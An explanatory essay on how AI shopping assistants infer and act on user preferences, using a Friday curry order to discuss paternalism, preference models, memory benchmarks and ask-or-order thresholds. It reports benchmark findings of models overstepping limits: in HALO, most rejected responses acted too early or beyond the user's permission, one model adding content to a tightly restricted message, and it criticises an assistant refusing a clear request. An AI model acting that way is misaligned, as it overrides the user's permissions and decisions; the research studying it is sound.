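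Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant in place of preferences. Such an assistant would stay uncertain about what its user wants, and would not assume that what it learned in one setting applies in another. When a choice was hard, it would help the user make an informed decision without claiming to know the best answer. It would understand the values behind a request, which can sometimes take priority over the request itself. It would also respect other people, so it might refuse to help harm them. It would still learn each user's preferences, but would treat them as information about how to help.

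On Friday, this assistant would probably mention the vegetables once, since it knows why the user cares about them, and then order the curry. The ideal leaves room for disagreement, because respect for the user's autonomy favours ordering the curry, while priority for their values could favour a second reminder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer the ideal as a set of suggestions and leave the details for society to negotiate.

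One defense of preference satisfaction comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose view Infante and colleagues describe. He agrees that satisfying a preference isn't the same as making someone better off. He defines a preference as a person's ranking of options after weighing everything they think relevant. On his view, people's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them when they are well informed and thinking of their own interests. An assistant could therefore still use preferences without treating them as the final standard.

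Values that share no common scale also cause more trouble for some theories than for others. Bernheim and Rangel's ranking is often incomplete, and they tell the analyst to accept the gaps. So if someone can't compare a pleasant evening with a good habit, their criterion would not require ranking one above the other.

Another reply is that somebody has to set the standards for a good assistant, and if the company that sells it does so, the company's values may replace the user's. Preferences at least belong to the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to help set the standards. This answers the objection in principle, but a user who disagrees with the resulting standards is still subject to them.

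Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, people usually know how they want to trade quality against cost, and a system can reasonably learn those trade-offs. This applies to restocking paper towels and to much of the Friday order. It applies less when the assistant can also read the user's calendar, savings goals and messages, because these show that dinner competes with other things the user values.

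### Overriding a clear request

If the assistant refuses to order the curry because it has concluded that the user would rather cook, it acts paternalistically. The user can fairly complain that it has taken over their decision, even if they later enjoy the vegetables. The user has also eaten this curry sixteen times and can judge the evening ahead better than software can. Sunstein and Thaler suggest that people choose better where they have experience and good information, as with ice cream flavours. A company that sells groceries would also find it convenient to conclude that its customers, on reflection, would rather cook.

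Sunstein and Thaler nevertheless argue that some paternalism is unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put the food in some order, and the order affects what people take. She could arrange it at random, or to make customers as fat as possible, but nobody would recommend either. It is also hard to give people what they would choose on their own, because some have no settled preference until they see the display. So she may as well put the fruit first, as long as anyone who wants dessert can still get it easily. The same reasoning applies to what the app puts at the top of its screen.

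This defence does not justify refusing a request. A user who has typed "Order the curry" already has a preference, and the assistant has no display left to arrange. Sunstein and Thaler themselves insist that people should generally be free to opt out, with very little effort in the mildest cases. A reminder that the user can dismiss with one tap meets that condition, but five screens of questions about diet would not, even if the user could still order the curry at the end.

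The way an assistant influences its user also matters. Infante and colleagues report that Hausman and Welch distinguish rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their decisions, from "shaping", which exploits flaws in how they decide. An assistant gives the user a reason if it says that the spinach will be off by Monday, but if it makes the curry's picture grey and unappetising, it tries to get the same result without giving a reason.

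Sunstein and Thaler reject the view that freedom of choice should prevail whatever the consequences, and sometimes an assistant should not simply do as it is told. They cite the political theorist Dennis Thompson's conditions for justified paternalism: the person's judgement is impaired, the intervention is temporary and reversible, and it prevents a serious and irreversible harm. The curry case does not meet the first or last condition. But suppose a user with a severe peanut allergy forgets that the restaurant changed its recipe and orders a sauce that now contains peanuts. Like the pedestrian who looks the wrong way, they have misunderstood what they are choosing, and the mistake could kill them.

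Even then, the assistant can leave the decision to the user. It can hold the order, explain about the peanuts and ask whether to go ahead. If the user answers that the meal is for a friend, the assistant can place the order after a few seconds' delay. Stronger measures make sense mainly when asking can't work, as with a young child or someone with advanced dementia. Bernheim and Rangel regard these people's choices as an insufficient guide to their welfare, and suggest drawing on the choices of similar people who can understand the options.

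## How an assistant estimates what the user wants now

When the user hasn't asked for anything, the assistant has to estimate what they would choose. The simplest way is to count their past choices. If the user ordered curry on 16 of the last 20 Fridays, the estimate for this Friday is 80%. This method gives an order from more than four months ago as much weight as last week's.

### Giving recent choices more weight

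One remedy is to make each older week count for less, for example 0.8 times as much as the week after it. Last Friday then has a weight of 1, the Friday before it 0.8, the one before that 0.64, and so on. The estimate is

chance of curry = total weight of the curry Fridays ÷ total weight of all the Fridays

The estimate falls to about 40% if the four exceptions were the most recent four Fridays, and rises to about 98% if they were the earliest four. The plain count gives 80% in both cases, although the first user seems to be moving away from the curry and the second seems to have settled on it.

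The weighting depends on when the exceptions happened, not why. The estimate for curry is 40% both for a user who had a cold for a month and for one who no longer likes curry, but only the first is likely to want it again next week. The weighting also doesn't account for patterns. If a user strictly alternates between curry and soup, the estimate for curry is about 56% right after a curry, when the true chance is zero. A curry eaten last night would raise tonight's estimate, although satiation makes a second one less appealing. The method also counts every order as evidence of what the user prefers, even if some were lapses or responses to the assistant's own suggestions.

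Reacting faster also makes the estimate less steady. With a factor of 0.8, the latest five Fridays carry about 68% of the total weight, and last Friday's order alone moves the estimate by 20 percentage points. A factor closer to 1 would suit someone with steady tastes. Designers can choose the factor that would have best predicted past orders.

### Predicting when someone will buy again

For household goods, timing matters more than taste. Someone who bought dishwasher tablets yesterday still likes them but doesn't need more. Amazon's researchers worked on this problem for the shop's repeat-purchase recommendations, which Bhagat, Muralidharan and colleagues (2018) describe in *Buy It Again*. According to *Old Stats, New Tricks*, their method builds on a Poisson-gamma model, which assumes that each customer buys a product at random moments but at a steady average rate. The estimate of that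 rate combines the customer's own record with what is typical for the product:

purchases per week = (k + α) ÷ (t + β)

Here k is the number of times the customer has bought the product again, t is the number of weeks observed, and α and β describe customers in general. Suppose α is 2 and β is 20, so a typical customer buys tablets once every ten weeks. A customer who has bought them again five times in 20 weeks gets an estimate of 7 ÷ 40, or about one purchase every six weeks. That lies between the typical rate and their own rate of one every four weeks, and their own rate counts for more as their record grows.

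In the basic model, a customer is as likely to buy tablets the day after a purchase as a month later, which is clearly wrong when the box is still full. Amazon used a modified version of this model. Target's *Elevating Guest Repurchasing Behavior Using Buy It Again Recommendations* describes a different approach, a Hawkes process, in which each purchase temporarily raises the chance of another. The retailer's example is strawberries, where the chance of a repeat purchase changes with the time since the last one. Eating curry for dinner can instead make someone less likely to want it again soon, so a model designed for groceries could suggest it too early.

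### Why accuracy scores favour repeats

Next-basket recommendation means predicting everything a customer will buy on their next shopping trip. *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check* (Li, Jullien and colleagues, 2023) divided each basket into repeat items, which the customer had bought before, and explore items, which were new to them. Repeat items made up 19% of the average basket in one set of shopping records, 41% in another and 60% in a third, which came from the grocery delivery company Instacart.

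A common score for these predictions is recall, the share of the items a customer actually buys that appear in the recommended list. If a customer buys six repeat items and four new ones, and the list includes three of the repeats and none of the new items, recall is 30%. That combined figure doesn't show that recall was 50% for repeat items and zero for new ones.

Li and colleagues found that recommending the ten items a customer had bought most often reached a recall of 33% on the Instacart data, while several more complex neural networks scored between 7% and 21%. The best method, which combined purchase frequency with recency and the habits of similar shoppers, reached 36%, so most of its accuracy came from purchase frequency.

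The simple method found 54% of the repeat items. Three neural networks that mostly recommended new products found less than 4% of the new items. A shopper has usually bought only dozens of products, while the shop sells thousands, so a guess at a repeat is much more likely to be right. A system optimized for overall recall will therefore fill its list with repeats, even if customers also want help finding something new.

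The same thing happens with the Friday curry. A system that always predicts curry is right on 16 of 20 Fridays and misses all four exceptions. Another system might detect two of the exceptions but also raise three false alarms. It would be right on only 15 Fridays, even though it can sometimes detect that the user wants something else and the first system never does.

In *Are We Really Achieving Better Beyond-Accuracy Performance in Next Basket Recommendation?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached the best accuracy then known without predicting which new items a customer would want. They recommended items the customer had bought before to secure accuracy, and chose new items only to raise scores for diversity and for fairness between products. This beat existing methods on seven of eight such scores. They did not present it as progress, since the customer was unlikely to want the new items,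 and they suggested reporting accuracy for repeat and new items separately.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has since tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on a related forecasting task. A model ranks 16 social media posts, one of which the user will respond to positively soon afterwards, and scores higher the nearer it places that post to the top. The best of eight systems scored 35%, while a random order would average about 18%. The systems could read weeks of the user's activity, so the low scores suggest that much of a person's next choice is unpredictable even with a detailed record.

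### How language-model assistants store preferences

A language model can use evidence that isn't in a purchase count, such as a message saying the user has a cold. One way is to give the model the user's whole history with every request. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the model then had to read about 417,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each time. A memory system that kept notes reduced this to a few thousand.

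When the user makes a request, an assistant that stores notes about them typically retrieves the notes closest in meaning to the request and gives them to the model. A request for dinner ideas would bring up notes about dinner, but it might not bring up a message about a new medication, even if the medication is the reason the user can't eat their usual meal.

*TRANSMEM* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of retrieval by similarity, because the event that changed a preference may have little in common with the request. For example, someone who used to like quick workouts alone may prefer long outdoor activities with others after joining a hiking group. If a system stores the old and new preferences as separate notes, the model has to work out how they are related. The *TRANSMEM* software instead stores the two together, with the reason for the change and the date it took effect.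 On a test with long conversation histories, it answered 64.7% of questions correctly, against 61.6% for the next-best memory system.

In *AlpsBench*, Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots and found that memory systems improved recall of facts about the user but did not reliably produce answers that fitted the user's preferences. Real conversations can also mislead an assistant about whose preferences they express. For instance, a middle-aged professional might once have played the part of a student, and would not want that background in their CV. An order history can mislead it in the same way when the user chooses a mild dish for a guest.

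### Evidence, scope and status

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats an assistant's memory as a set of beliefs about the user's current state. It uses Bayes' rule, as Evans and colleagues' program did, to describe how these beliefs should change, but it allows that the user may have changed since the previous observation.

Suppose the assistant considers two states. In a "curry phase", the user orders curry on 90% of Fridays. If they have moved on, they order it on 20%. Each week, there is a 10% chance of switching from either state to the other. The assistant was 90% sure last week that the user was in a curry phase, so before tonight's order its belief is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The user then orders soup. The chance of passing up the curry is 10% in a curry phase and 80% otherwise, so the two states get these weights:

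- curry phase: 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.082
- moved on: 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.144

The assistant now puts the probability that the user is in a curry phase at 0.082 ÷ (0.082 + 0.144), or about 36%, down from its earlier estimate, and it puts the probability of curry next Friday at 47%.

Now suppose the user mentions a cold, and that people with colds avoid curry 90% of the time in a curry phase and 95% of the time otherwise. The soup is then almost no evidence of the user's tastes, so the belief stays at about 81% and the estimate for next Friday is 72%. Recency weighting would treat the soup the same way with or without the cold.

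Lu and colleagues use the rule as a guide to what a memory should contain, and their software does not calculate these probabilities. Instead, a small language model reads the history and the current request, then writes a short list of records for a larger model to use. Each record has a claim, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations where it applies) and its status. For the curry user, the records might look like this:

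| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the curry | 16 of the last 20 Fridays | Friday dinner | Active |
| Wants something soothing | Message this afternoon | While the cold lasts | Active |
| Likes dishes very hot | Request in March | All restaurants | Superseded by a request for medium heat |
| Likes hearing about dessert offers | Three past orders | All restaurants | Retracted by the user |

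The status field can separate claims that are out of date from claims the user has told the assistant to stop using, which a single probability can't do. For example, the user no longer wants very hot dishes, but they may still love dessert even though they have told the assistant to stop using that fact.

Lu and colleagues tested the software on 5,000 questions that depended on a user's preferences. One of the two large models they tried answered 53.7% correctly with the software, 48.9% with the best rival memory system, and 56.9% when it read the full history. The records were about a sixtieth as long as that history.

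They also tested it on 771 errands, such as ordering deliveries, with four attempts at each. The model succeeded on all four attempts for 13.1% of the errands, about the same as with the full history. With a plain summary of the history, it succeeded at least once on 61% of the errands but all four times on only 7%. An assistant that gets an order right on only some attempts would be hard to trust with a payment card.

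The four-part format seems to explain only a little of the improvement. Choosing what is relevant to the user's request mattered much more. Retraining the software to write records without evidence, scope and status lowered accuracy on the questions by 1.3 points with one large model and 1.9 with the other. Hiding the request from the software while it wrote the records lowered accuracy by about 14 points.

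Even an accurate label may have no effect. In a set of small tests, the software correctly marked a preference as retracted in all ten cases, but of the two large models that read the records, one answered only one of the ten questions correctly and the other only two. With superseded preferences, they answered nine out of ten correctly. An assistant might therefore mention dessert despite a clear note that the user doesn't want to hear about it.

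### Changes the user never announces

People rarely tell an assistant that an old preference no longer applies. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer this. In one example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The user never mentions cycling again, but the assistant should realise that they can't cycle for now.

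The test has 400 such scenarios, spread through conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, with three questions about each. One asks directly whether the old fact is still true. Another assumes that it is, for instance by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The last is an ordinary request, such as asking for a commuting plan for the week, which the assistant can handle well only if it takes the injury into account.

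In half of the scenarios, the new information concerns the same fact as the old, such as where the user lives. In the rest, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the leg and the cycling. The best existing model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, with these results:

| Question | Same fact changes | One change undermines another fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old fact | 92% | 69% |
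| Assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Makes an ordinary request | 71% | 55% |

Its average was 55.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%, and most of the memory systems scored below 10%, though those ran on an older, smaller model.

Models scored low on questions worded as if the old fact were still true, and "Get me my usual" is a request of that kind. Suppose a user mentions on Tuesday that a doctor has put them on a bland diet, then asks for their usual on Friday. A model might answer correctly if asked whether the user can eat spicy food, yet order their usual curry without comment. The user may have forgotten the diet or decided to ignore it, so the assistant should mention it before ordering.

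Chao and colleagues examined the errors of one memory system. It retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that asked about or assumed the old fact. Even when it retrieved the new information, it gave wrong answers to 99% of the questions that assumed the old fact. When new information arrived, the system often found the conflicting old note but marked only 3.3% of those notes for updating.

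They then built a system that decides, as each message arrives, which old notes to keep, replace or block. It raised the same small model's average score from 8.7% to 68%, with the largest gain on questions that contain a false assumption. On ordinary requests, the new system scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini. The same team designed the test and the system, so the result needs independent confirmation.

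Some of the test's expected inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into their boot. The expected inference is that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be on holiday. If so, an assistant that deleted their home address would be making a different kind of mistake. Asking the user would be safer when the clue is that indirect.

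### Knowing when a preference is irrelevant

A preference can be current but irrelevant to a request. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. A memory system that searches for notes about music will find the preference, and the model may recommend fast songs.

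They tested models on 953 pairs of a stored preference and a request. For each pair, the model had to decide whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside more general suggestions, or base the answer mainly on it. If the curry user asked for "something for a sore throat", the model should ignore the habit. If they asked for dinner ideas, it could include the curry among several suggestions, and if they asked for "the usual", it should suggest only the curry.

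When the right decision was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time. The four models did so 6% to 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12%, even though they had instructions to check whether each preference applied. When the preference should dominate, three of the four models were correct 82% to 96% of the time. When there were several preferences to sort at once, people got every decision right in 73% of cases, and no model did so in more than 6%.

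Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their results only partly support this, since the smallest model did worst when there was only one preference to consider. The stronger finding is that all four models used preferences too readily but seldom overlooked relevant ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

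The team proposes reasoning backwards from the user's words. For each possible intention, the software predicts how the user would have phrased the request, then checks which prediction is closest to what they wrote. Someone who wanted the curry would probably have typed "curry" or "the usual", so a request for something light suggests that they want something else. The method fixed about 80% of the faulty answers the researchers had collected from a commercial assistant. On their own harder test with several preferences, it got every decision right in only 24% of cases.

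### Interests that last and interests that fade

An assistant should expect preferences to change about as often as they have in the past. Jiang and colleagues tracked 1,554 sustained interests among 200 users over 30 days. They classified 77% as reinforced, meaning that the user kept returning to them, 13% as fading, 8% as emerging and 1% as short bursts. Assuming that an established interest will continue is therefore usually right, except for the roughly one in eight that were fading.

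These shares describe social media activity over a single month, so they may not apply to dinner or to longer periods. The researchers also left out interests with too little evidence, which probably made the remaining ones look more stable. The users are partly artificial. Meta's underlying data combined the activity of similar people to protect privacy, and a language model then added biographies, messages and other details.

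Most of the activity was posts that users had skipped. Jiang and colleagues did not count a single skip as a dislike, because the person might have been busy, but they did count many skips of similar posts in a short time. An assistant could treat unanswered notifications the same way. Ignoring "Your usual curry?" once means little, but a user who ignores it six times in a row probably doesn't want the offer.

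The researchers then asked models questions after a short-lived interest, such as planning a cruise, had ended. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated interest in 26% of answers when it used a written summary of the user that it had updated over time, and in 51% when it used Mem0, a commercial memory product that retrieves individual facts. Agents that searched the user's files relied on the outdated interest in 37% to 40% of answers. They could easily find the old interest but often failed to detect that it had ended.

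Using a written memory had mixed effects on over-personalisation, which means using true information about someone where it is unnecessary, repetitive or intrusive. On three tests of restraint, GPT-5.5 scored 75% when it read the full history and 71% with a written memory. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 57% to 70% with the memory. The difference was clearest when the history included a private event such as a bereavement or an illness. In those cases, Gemini revealed private information in 37% of its answers with the full history and 6.5% with the memory.

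To check whether Gemini improved because it wrote more discreet notes, the researchers swapped the two models' memories. Gemini did better with GPT-5.5's notes than with its own, and GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's, so discretion in the notes can't explain Gemini's improvement. The two models seem to treat the same kind of information differently depending on whether it appears in a raw history or a summary. A designer therefore can't assume that adding a memory will make an assistant more or less tactful without testing that particular model.

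### Whether the user endorses the forecast

An assistant could predict every Friday order correctly without knowing whether the user was glad of the curry or wished they had cooked. The usual tests don't measure this. Next-basket tests give credit for predicting anything the customer goes on to buy, and the feed-ranking test gives credit for any post the user responds to positively, even if they later wish they had put the phone down. Other tests use people's judgements instead of behaviour, but Feng and colleagues, who had annotators decide what each user wanted, acknowledge that no perfectly objective standard exists for this.

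According to the theory behind Lu and colleagues' software, a good memory should minimise the expected loss, a measure of how badly the assistant's action serves a user in a given state. Whoever defines the loss has to decide whether ordering the curry serves a user who craves it but planned to cook.

The user can supply some of the missing evidence directly. They might say, "Stop suggesting the curry, I'm trying to cook more", and still order it on most Fridays. The 80% forecast would remain accurate, but the assistant would need a record of the request to know that the user doesn't want it to suggest the curry.

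## When to suggest, ask or order without asking

An assistant that estimates an 80% chance that the user wants curry tonight still has to decide whether to ask, order or stay silent. The best choice depends on how much the user gains if the guess is right and loses if it is wrong.

### Weighing an unwanted order against a missed one

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a rule for such decisions used in LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that helped people schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want their calendar. Depending on this estimate, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for them to check.

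Under the rule, the software picks the option with the highest expected utility for the user:

expected utility = p × (value if the user wants the service) + (1 − p) × (value if they do not)

Here p is the estimated probability that the user wants it. Suppose the three options for the curry have these values:

| Option | User wants the curry | User does not | Expected utility at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
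| Order without asking | +2 | −10 | −0.4 |
| Ask "Your usual curry?" | +1 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 80%, the assistant should ask. Setting the expected utilities of two options equal gives the probability at which the better choice changes:

- silence or asking: 0 = p − 0.5 × (1 − p), so p = 1/3
- asking or ordering: p − 0.5 × (1 − p) = 2p − 10 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.905

The threshold for ordering without asking is high because it saves the user little. Compared with asking, ordering the curry is 1 unit better if the user wants it and 9.5 units worse if they don't, so the assistant would have to be right at least 9.5 times as often as it is wrong.

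If the user can cancel easily, so that a mistaken order loses 2 units instead of 10, the threshold for ordering falls to 60%, and at 80% the assistant should order without asking. Amazon's Auto Buy allows 24 hours to cancel before an item ships, so the loss from an unwanted T-shirt can be small. A curry may be harder to cancel because the restaurant may start cooking it within minutes.

The values also depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when someone is absorbed in another task, and that silence does more harm when they are in a hurry. If an unwanted question does 3 units of harm instead of 0.5, the assistant should stay silent until it is 75% sure. But the threshold for ordering without asking also falls, from 0.905 to 0.875, because asking is now a worse alternative. If an unwanted question did more than 5 units of harm, asking would never be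 the best option. That would be a strange reason to order dinner unasked, since a user too busy for a question is probably too busy to notice a mistaken order and cancel it.

LookOut also did less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week. Similarly, an assistant that is confident about the restaurant but not the dish could open the menu. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with a long email, because people wanted time to read it. Its questions disappeared if the user ignored them.

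Users of LookOut could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. That suits a dinner assistant, because people differ in how much they mind an unwanted notification or meal. Someone who never wants the assistant to spend money without asking could set the threshold for ordering above any possible estimate.

The rule doesn't settle which of the user's wants p should measure. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user craves the curry but only a 30% chance that they would want it on reflection. The assistant should ask if p measures the craving and stay silent if p measures what the user would want on reflection.

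The value of −0.5 for an unwanted question also holds only if the user says no. If a quarter of users who didn't want the curry accepted it anyway, and each lost 4 units, the average loss from an unwanted question would be about 1.4 units, and the assistant would need to be 58% sure before asking. An open question such as "What would you like for dinner?" doesn't suggest a dish that the user might accept without wanting it, though it takes more effort to answer. The rule also treats each Friday separately, so it leaves out any effect the question might have on what the user wants later.

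### When the curry arrives unless the user cancels

An assistant could also order the curry by default and tell the user how to cancel. The message looks like a polite question, but a user who misses it still pays for the curry.

Suppose cancelling is as much trouble as dismissing a question, and let m be the share of users who don't want the curry but fail to cancel. At 80%, the expected utility of the default is

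0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × (0.5 + 9.5 × m) = 1.5 − 1.9 × m

If one in ten fails to cancel, the default is worth 1.31, well above the 0.7 for asking. If half fail to cancel, it is worth 0.55 and asking is better. The two are equal when about 42% fail to cancel. So a default can serve users well if they read their messages, but the assistant can't learn how many read them by counting the orders that go through.

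People may fail to cancel through inertia, because they are busy or put it off. Employees in Handel's study stayed in health plans that had become bad value, even though they had far more at stake than a dinner. People may also take a default as advice from someone who knows more than they do. That can be sensible when an employer has chosen a pension plan with expert help. It makes less sense for the curry, since the assistant's main evidence is the user's own past orders, and a user who trusts its choice may be deferring to their own habit.

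Defaults can have very large effects. In two German communities that enrolled households in green electricity automatically, well over 90% used it, compared with around 1% in other German towns, where people had to sign up. These figures don't show whether people stayed enrolled out of inertia or because they took the default as advice, and the two communities may have been unusually keen on green energy. Even so, the figures make it hard to treat a failure to cancel as agreement.

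### The cost of deciding and the cost of mistakes

Sunstein (2014) argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that the case for making people choose depends largely on the time and attention that decisions take and on the errors that leave people with something that doesn't suit them.

Suppose a question about paper towels causes the user 1 unit of trouble, while automatic deliveries are wrong 5% of the time and each wrong delivery causes 4 units. Automatic delivery then causes 0.2 units of trouble on average, so the user is better off without the question. For the curry, with a 20% chance of an error that causes 10 units of trouble, automatic ordering causes 2 units on average, so the question is worth asking. This comparison assumes that people choose correctly when asked. Where they often don't, as with health insurance, the trouble caused by their wrong choices must be counted too.

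Sunstein argues for active choice partly on the grounds that people develop their tastes by choosing. A user who has to pick dinner each week may find out that they like Ethiopian food, or that they care more about price than they thought. If the assistant orders their usual curry by default, they eat well enough but learn nothing about the rest of the menu. This benefit is easy to miss when comparing the drawbacks of each approach on a single evening. It is small for paper towels, since few people have a taste in them to develop.

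Some people would rather not choose, so this argument doesn't justify an assistant that always asks. They may be short of attention, or know that they lack information or have biases. Sunstein points out that many want an institution they trust to make decisions about their health or retirement. Insisting that they choose overrides this wish, so he calls it "choice-requiring paternalism". Asking is compatible with freedom of choice if people can decline and get a default instead.

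If a user says, "Just get me dinner on Fridays, I don't want to think about it", an assistant that keeps asking puts its designers' view of how people should spend Friday evening ahead of the user's. This is a persuasive argument that the assistant has permission to order without asking. But the instruction doesn't show what the user will want on a Friday two months later, and someone who has handed over the decision is less likely to notice that their tastes have changed. The assistant could follow the instruction, say each week what it is about to order, and check now and then whether the arrangement still suits the user.

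### How people feel about purchases they did not request

An order the user would have placed anyway may still annoy them. If the four exceptions in the user's record were the first four Fridays, the weighted count gives about a 98% chance that they want curry tonight, and under the rule the assistant should order without asking. But if the user dislikes being charged without being asked, a correct unasked order might be worth 0.5 to them instead of 2. Asking would then be better at any probability, because it is worth more than ordering unasked when they want the curry and does less harm when they don't.

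To find out how common this attitude is, Sunstein used a nationally representative survey of about 500 Americans, which he reported in 2014. Respondents imagined that an online bookseller had compiled a great deal of information about their preferences and could tell what they would buy before they did. He asked whether they would join a scheme in which it sent them those books and billed their credit card, and whether they would approve if the seller enrolled them without their explicit consent. He asked similar questions about a home monitor that detects when goods such as soap and toilet paper run out and buys more. People could return anything for a refund or leave the scheme.

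| Purchase | Would sign up | Would approve of enrolment without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 41% | 29% |
| Household goods | 38% | 31% |

Given its margin of error of 4.5 percentage points, the survey shows little difference between books and household goods. Consent mattered for both, but most people declined even when they could choose whether to join. In the question about books, the seller "knew" what people would buy, so anyone who took this literally had no reason to fear getting the wrong book. Those who declined may have objected to losing the choice, to the profile used to predict their purchases, or to the premise that any seller could know so much.

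In a smaller, informal survey of university students, most rejected automatic purchases of books, but 69% approved of the home monitor even without consent. Sunstein thought this suggested that younger people might be keener on predictive shopping for routine goods. The survey is weak evidence of a trend, but the answers fit the idea that the burden of choosing matters, since choosing a book can be a pleasure and few people enjoy choosing toilet paper.

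The survey questions were also hypothetical and came years before assistants like Auto Buy. Most respondents declined to join even though they could return the books for a refund, which isn't possible with a curry. Designers should therefore have assistants ask by default and let users change the setting.

### Testing when assistants speak up

Current language models tend to do too much. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models access to simulated email, calendars, messages and payment accounts, and to files about the user. As events unfolded, each model could stay silent, alert the user, prepare something, such as a draft, or act. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses.

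The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 73% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so 70%. Of the responses the annotators rejected, 61% came too early or went further than the evidence or the user's permission justified. Models acted too early almost three times as often as too late.

A comparison of two Gemini models shows why staying silent should sometimes count as a success. At 623 points where both had seen the same events, Gemini 3.1 Pro stepped in far more often than 3.8 Flash. It gained about 6 percentage points from additional acceptable interventions but lost about 21 by stepping in when it should have stayed silent. 3.8 Flash also did slightly more work before correctly staying silent (about 17 commands on average) than before stepping in acceptably.

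The annotators often rejected well-timed help because the model did too little or too much. More than half of the rejected alerts that were well timed offered too little help, such as a reminder about a repair without a usable contact. About three-quarters of the rejected actions that were well timed did too much. In one scenario, a user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 found this restriction but added a name, a location and a request. In most cases where an action did too much, another model had offered an acceptable alert or draft at the same point.

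The Friday curry most resembles what Pei and colleagues call an opportunity, an optional benefit that the user can miss without loss. All ten models stayed silent more often for opportunities than when something the user needed was missing, but their responses to opportunities were acceptable only 56% of the time. A language model built the scenarios, and the annotators had broadly similar backgrounds, so the percentages may not match what users would accept in daily life. The test also did not measure how people react to repeated interventions.

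Some assistants learn from such reactions. In *ProPerSim*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 people with different personalities going about their day at home. Every two and a half minutes, an assistant either made a suggestion or stayed silent. Another language model, playing the user, scored each response, with one point each for content, frequency and timing, and one for tone and safety together. Each night, the researchers trained the assistant to favour the responses that had scored higher.

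Over 14 simulated days, the average score rose from 2.2 to about 3.3 out of 4, and the share of suggestions that scored at least 3 rose from 51% to 72%. Much of the improvement came from making fewer suggestions. The assistant began with 24 an hour and ended with about six, which would still be a lot on a quiet evening.

Kim and colleagues also tested assistants that kept a record of events but did no training. An assistant that recorded the user's actions and its own suggestions did little better than one with no memory, but adding the user's ratings to the record helped.

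The training also improved results more for simulated users who were less open to new experiences, probably because the assistant learned to repeat suggestions that had already scored well and got no credit for novelty. An assistant trained this way on dinners might become very good at choosing when to offer curry but never mention the Ethiopian restaurant. The researchers suggest adding a score for variety.

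Results from simulated users can depend heavily on the model that plays the user. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained a small model for smartphones on simulated people's preferences. With GPT-4.1 playing the user, the assistant and the user agreed 88% of the time on whether the assistant should speak. They agreed 55% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1 70B.

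The researchers also showed 30 people short illustrated scenes, each with a response from the personalised assistant and one from an ordinary model. People preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons. They often rejected suggestions that came "too early" or "too late", and some preferred an assistant that asked before acting. However, the responses had been tailored to simulated characters the participants knew nothing about, so the 62% is better evidence that the assistant had learned to behave in ways people generally like than that it could adapt to each person.

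Xuan and colleagues include rules such as "Always ask before purchases over $50" among the preferences an assistant should learn. A user can state such a rule directly, which is safer for spending money than having the assistant infer it from their reactions.

*PRISM* (2026) updates Horvitz's approach by estimating separately whether a user needs help and whether they would accept it. The software speaks only if the estimated chance that the user will accept exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on how bad false alarms are compared with missed chances to help, and it rises when the user seems to need little help. In tests, this reduced false alarms without missing more cases where help was needed. Separate estimates would be useful for dinner suggestions, because a user with a full fridge may need no help but still say yes to a picture of a curry.

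In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whose assistant asked clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied, and made fewer follow-up requests to adjust the answer to their preferences. But the questions also changed how they engaged with the answer and relied on the assistant. The researchers recommend checking whether an assistant that takes the initiative affects how much users then inspect and question its answers. For example, a user who is asked "Medium or hot?" may feel well looked after and not reconsider whether they want curry.

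### What a seller gains from repetition

A seller can use the same rule with its own gains and losses in place of the user's. Suppose it earns 3 units from each curry ordered and loses 0.05 units of goodwill from each unwanted notification. It gains by sending "Your usual curry?" whenever the chance of an order is above about 1.6%. With the user's values, the assistant should stay silent below 33%. So even if two assistants had identical software and equally accurate predictions, one would pester its users more if it used the seller's values and the other used the user's.

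The conflict is greater with recurring orders. In *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment-card records to study ten popular subscription services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the subscription may lapse unless the customer enters the new details, so they have to decide whether they still want it. Cancellations rose sharply at those times. The economists estimated that customers' inattention increased the sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

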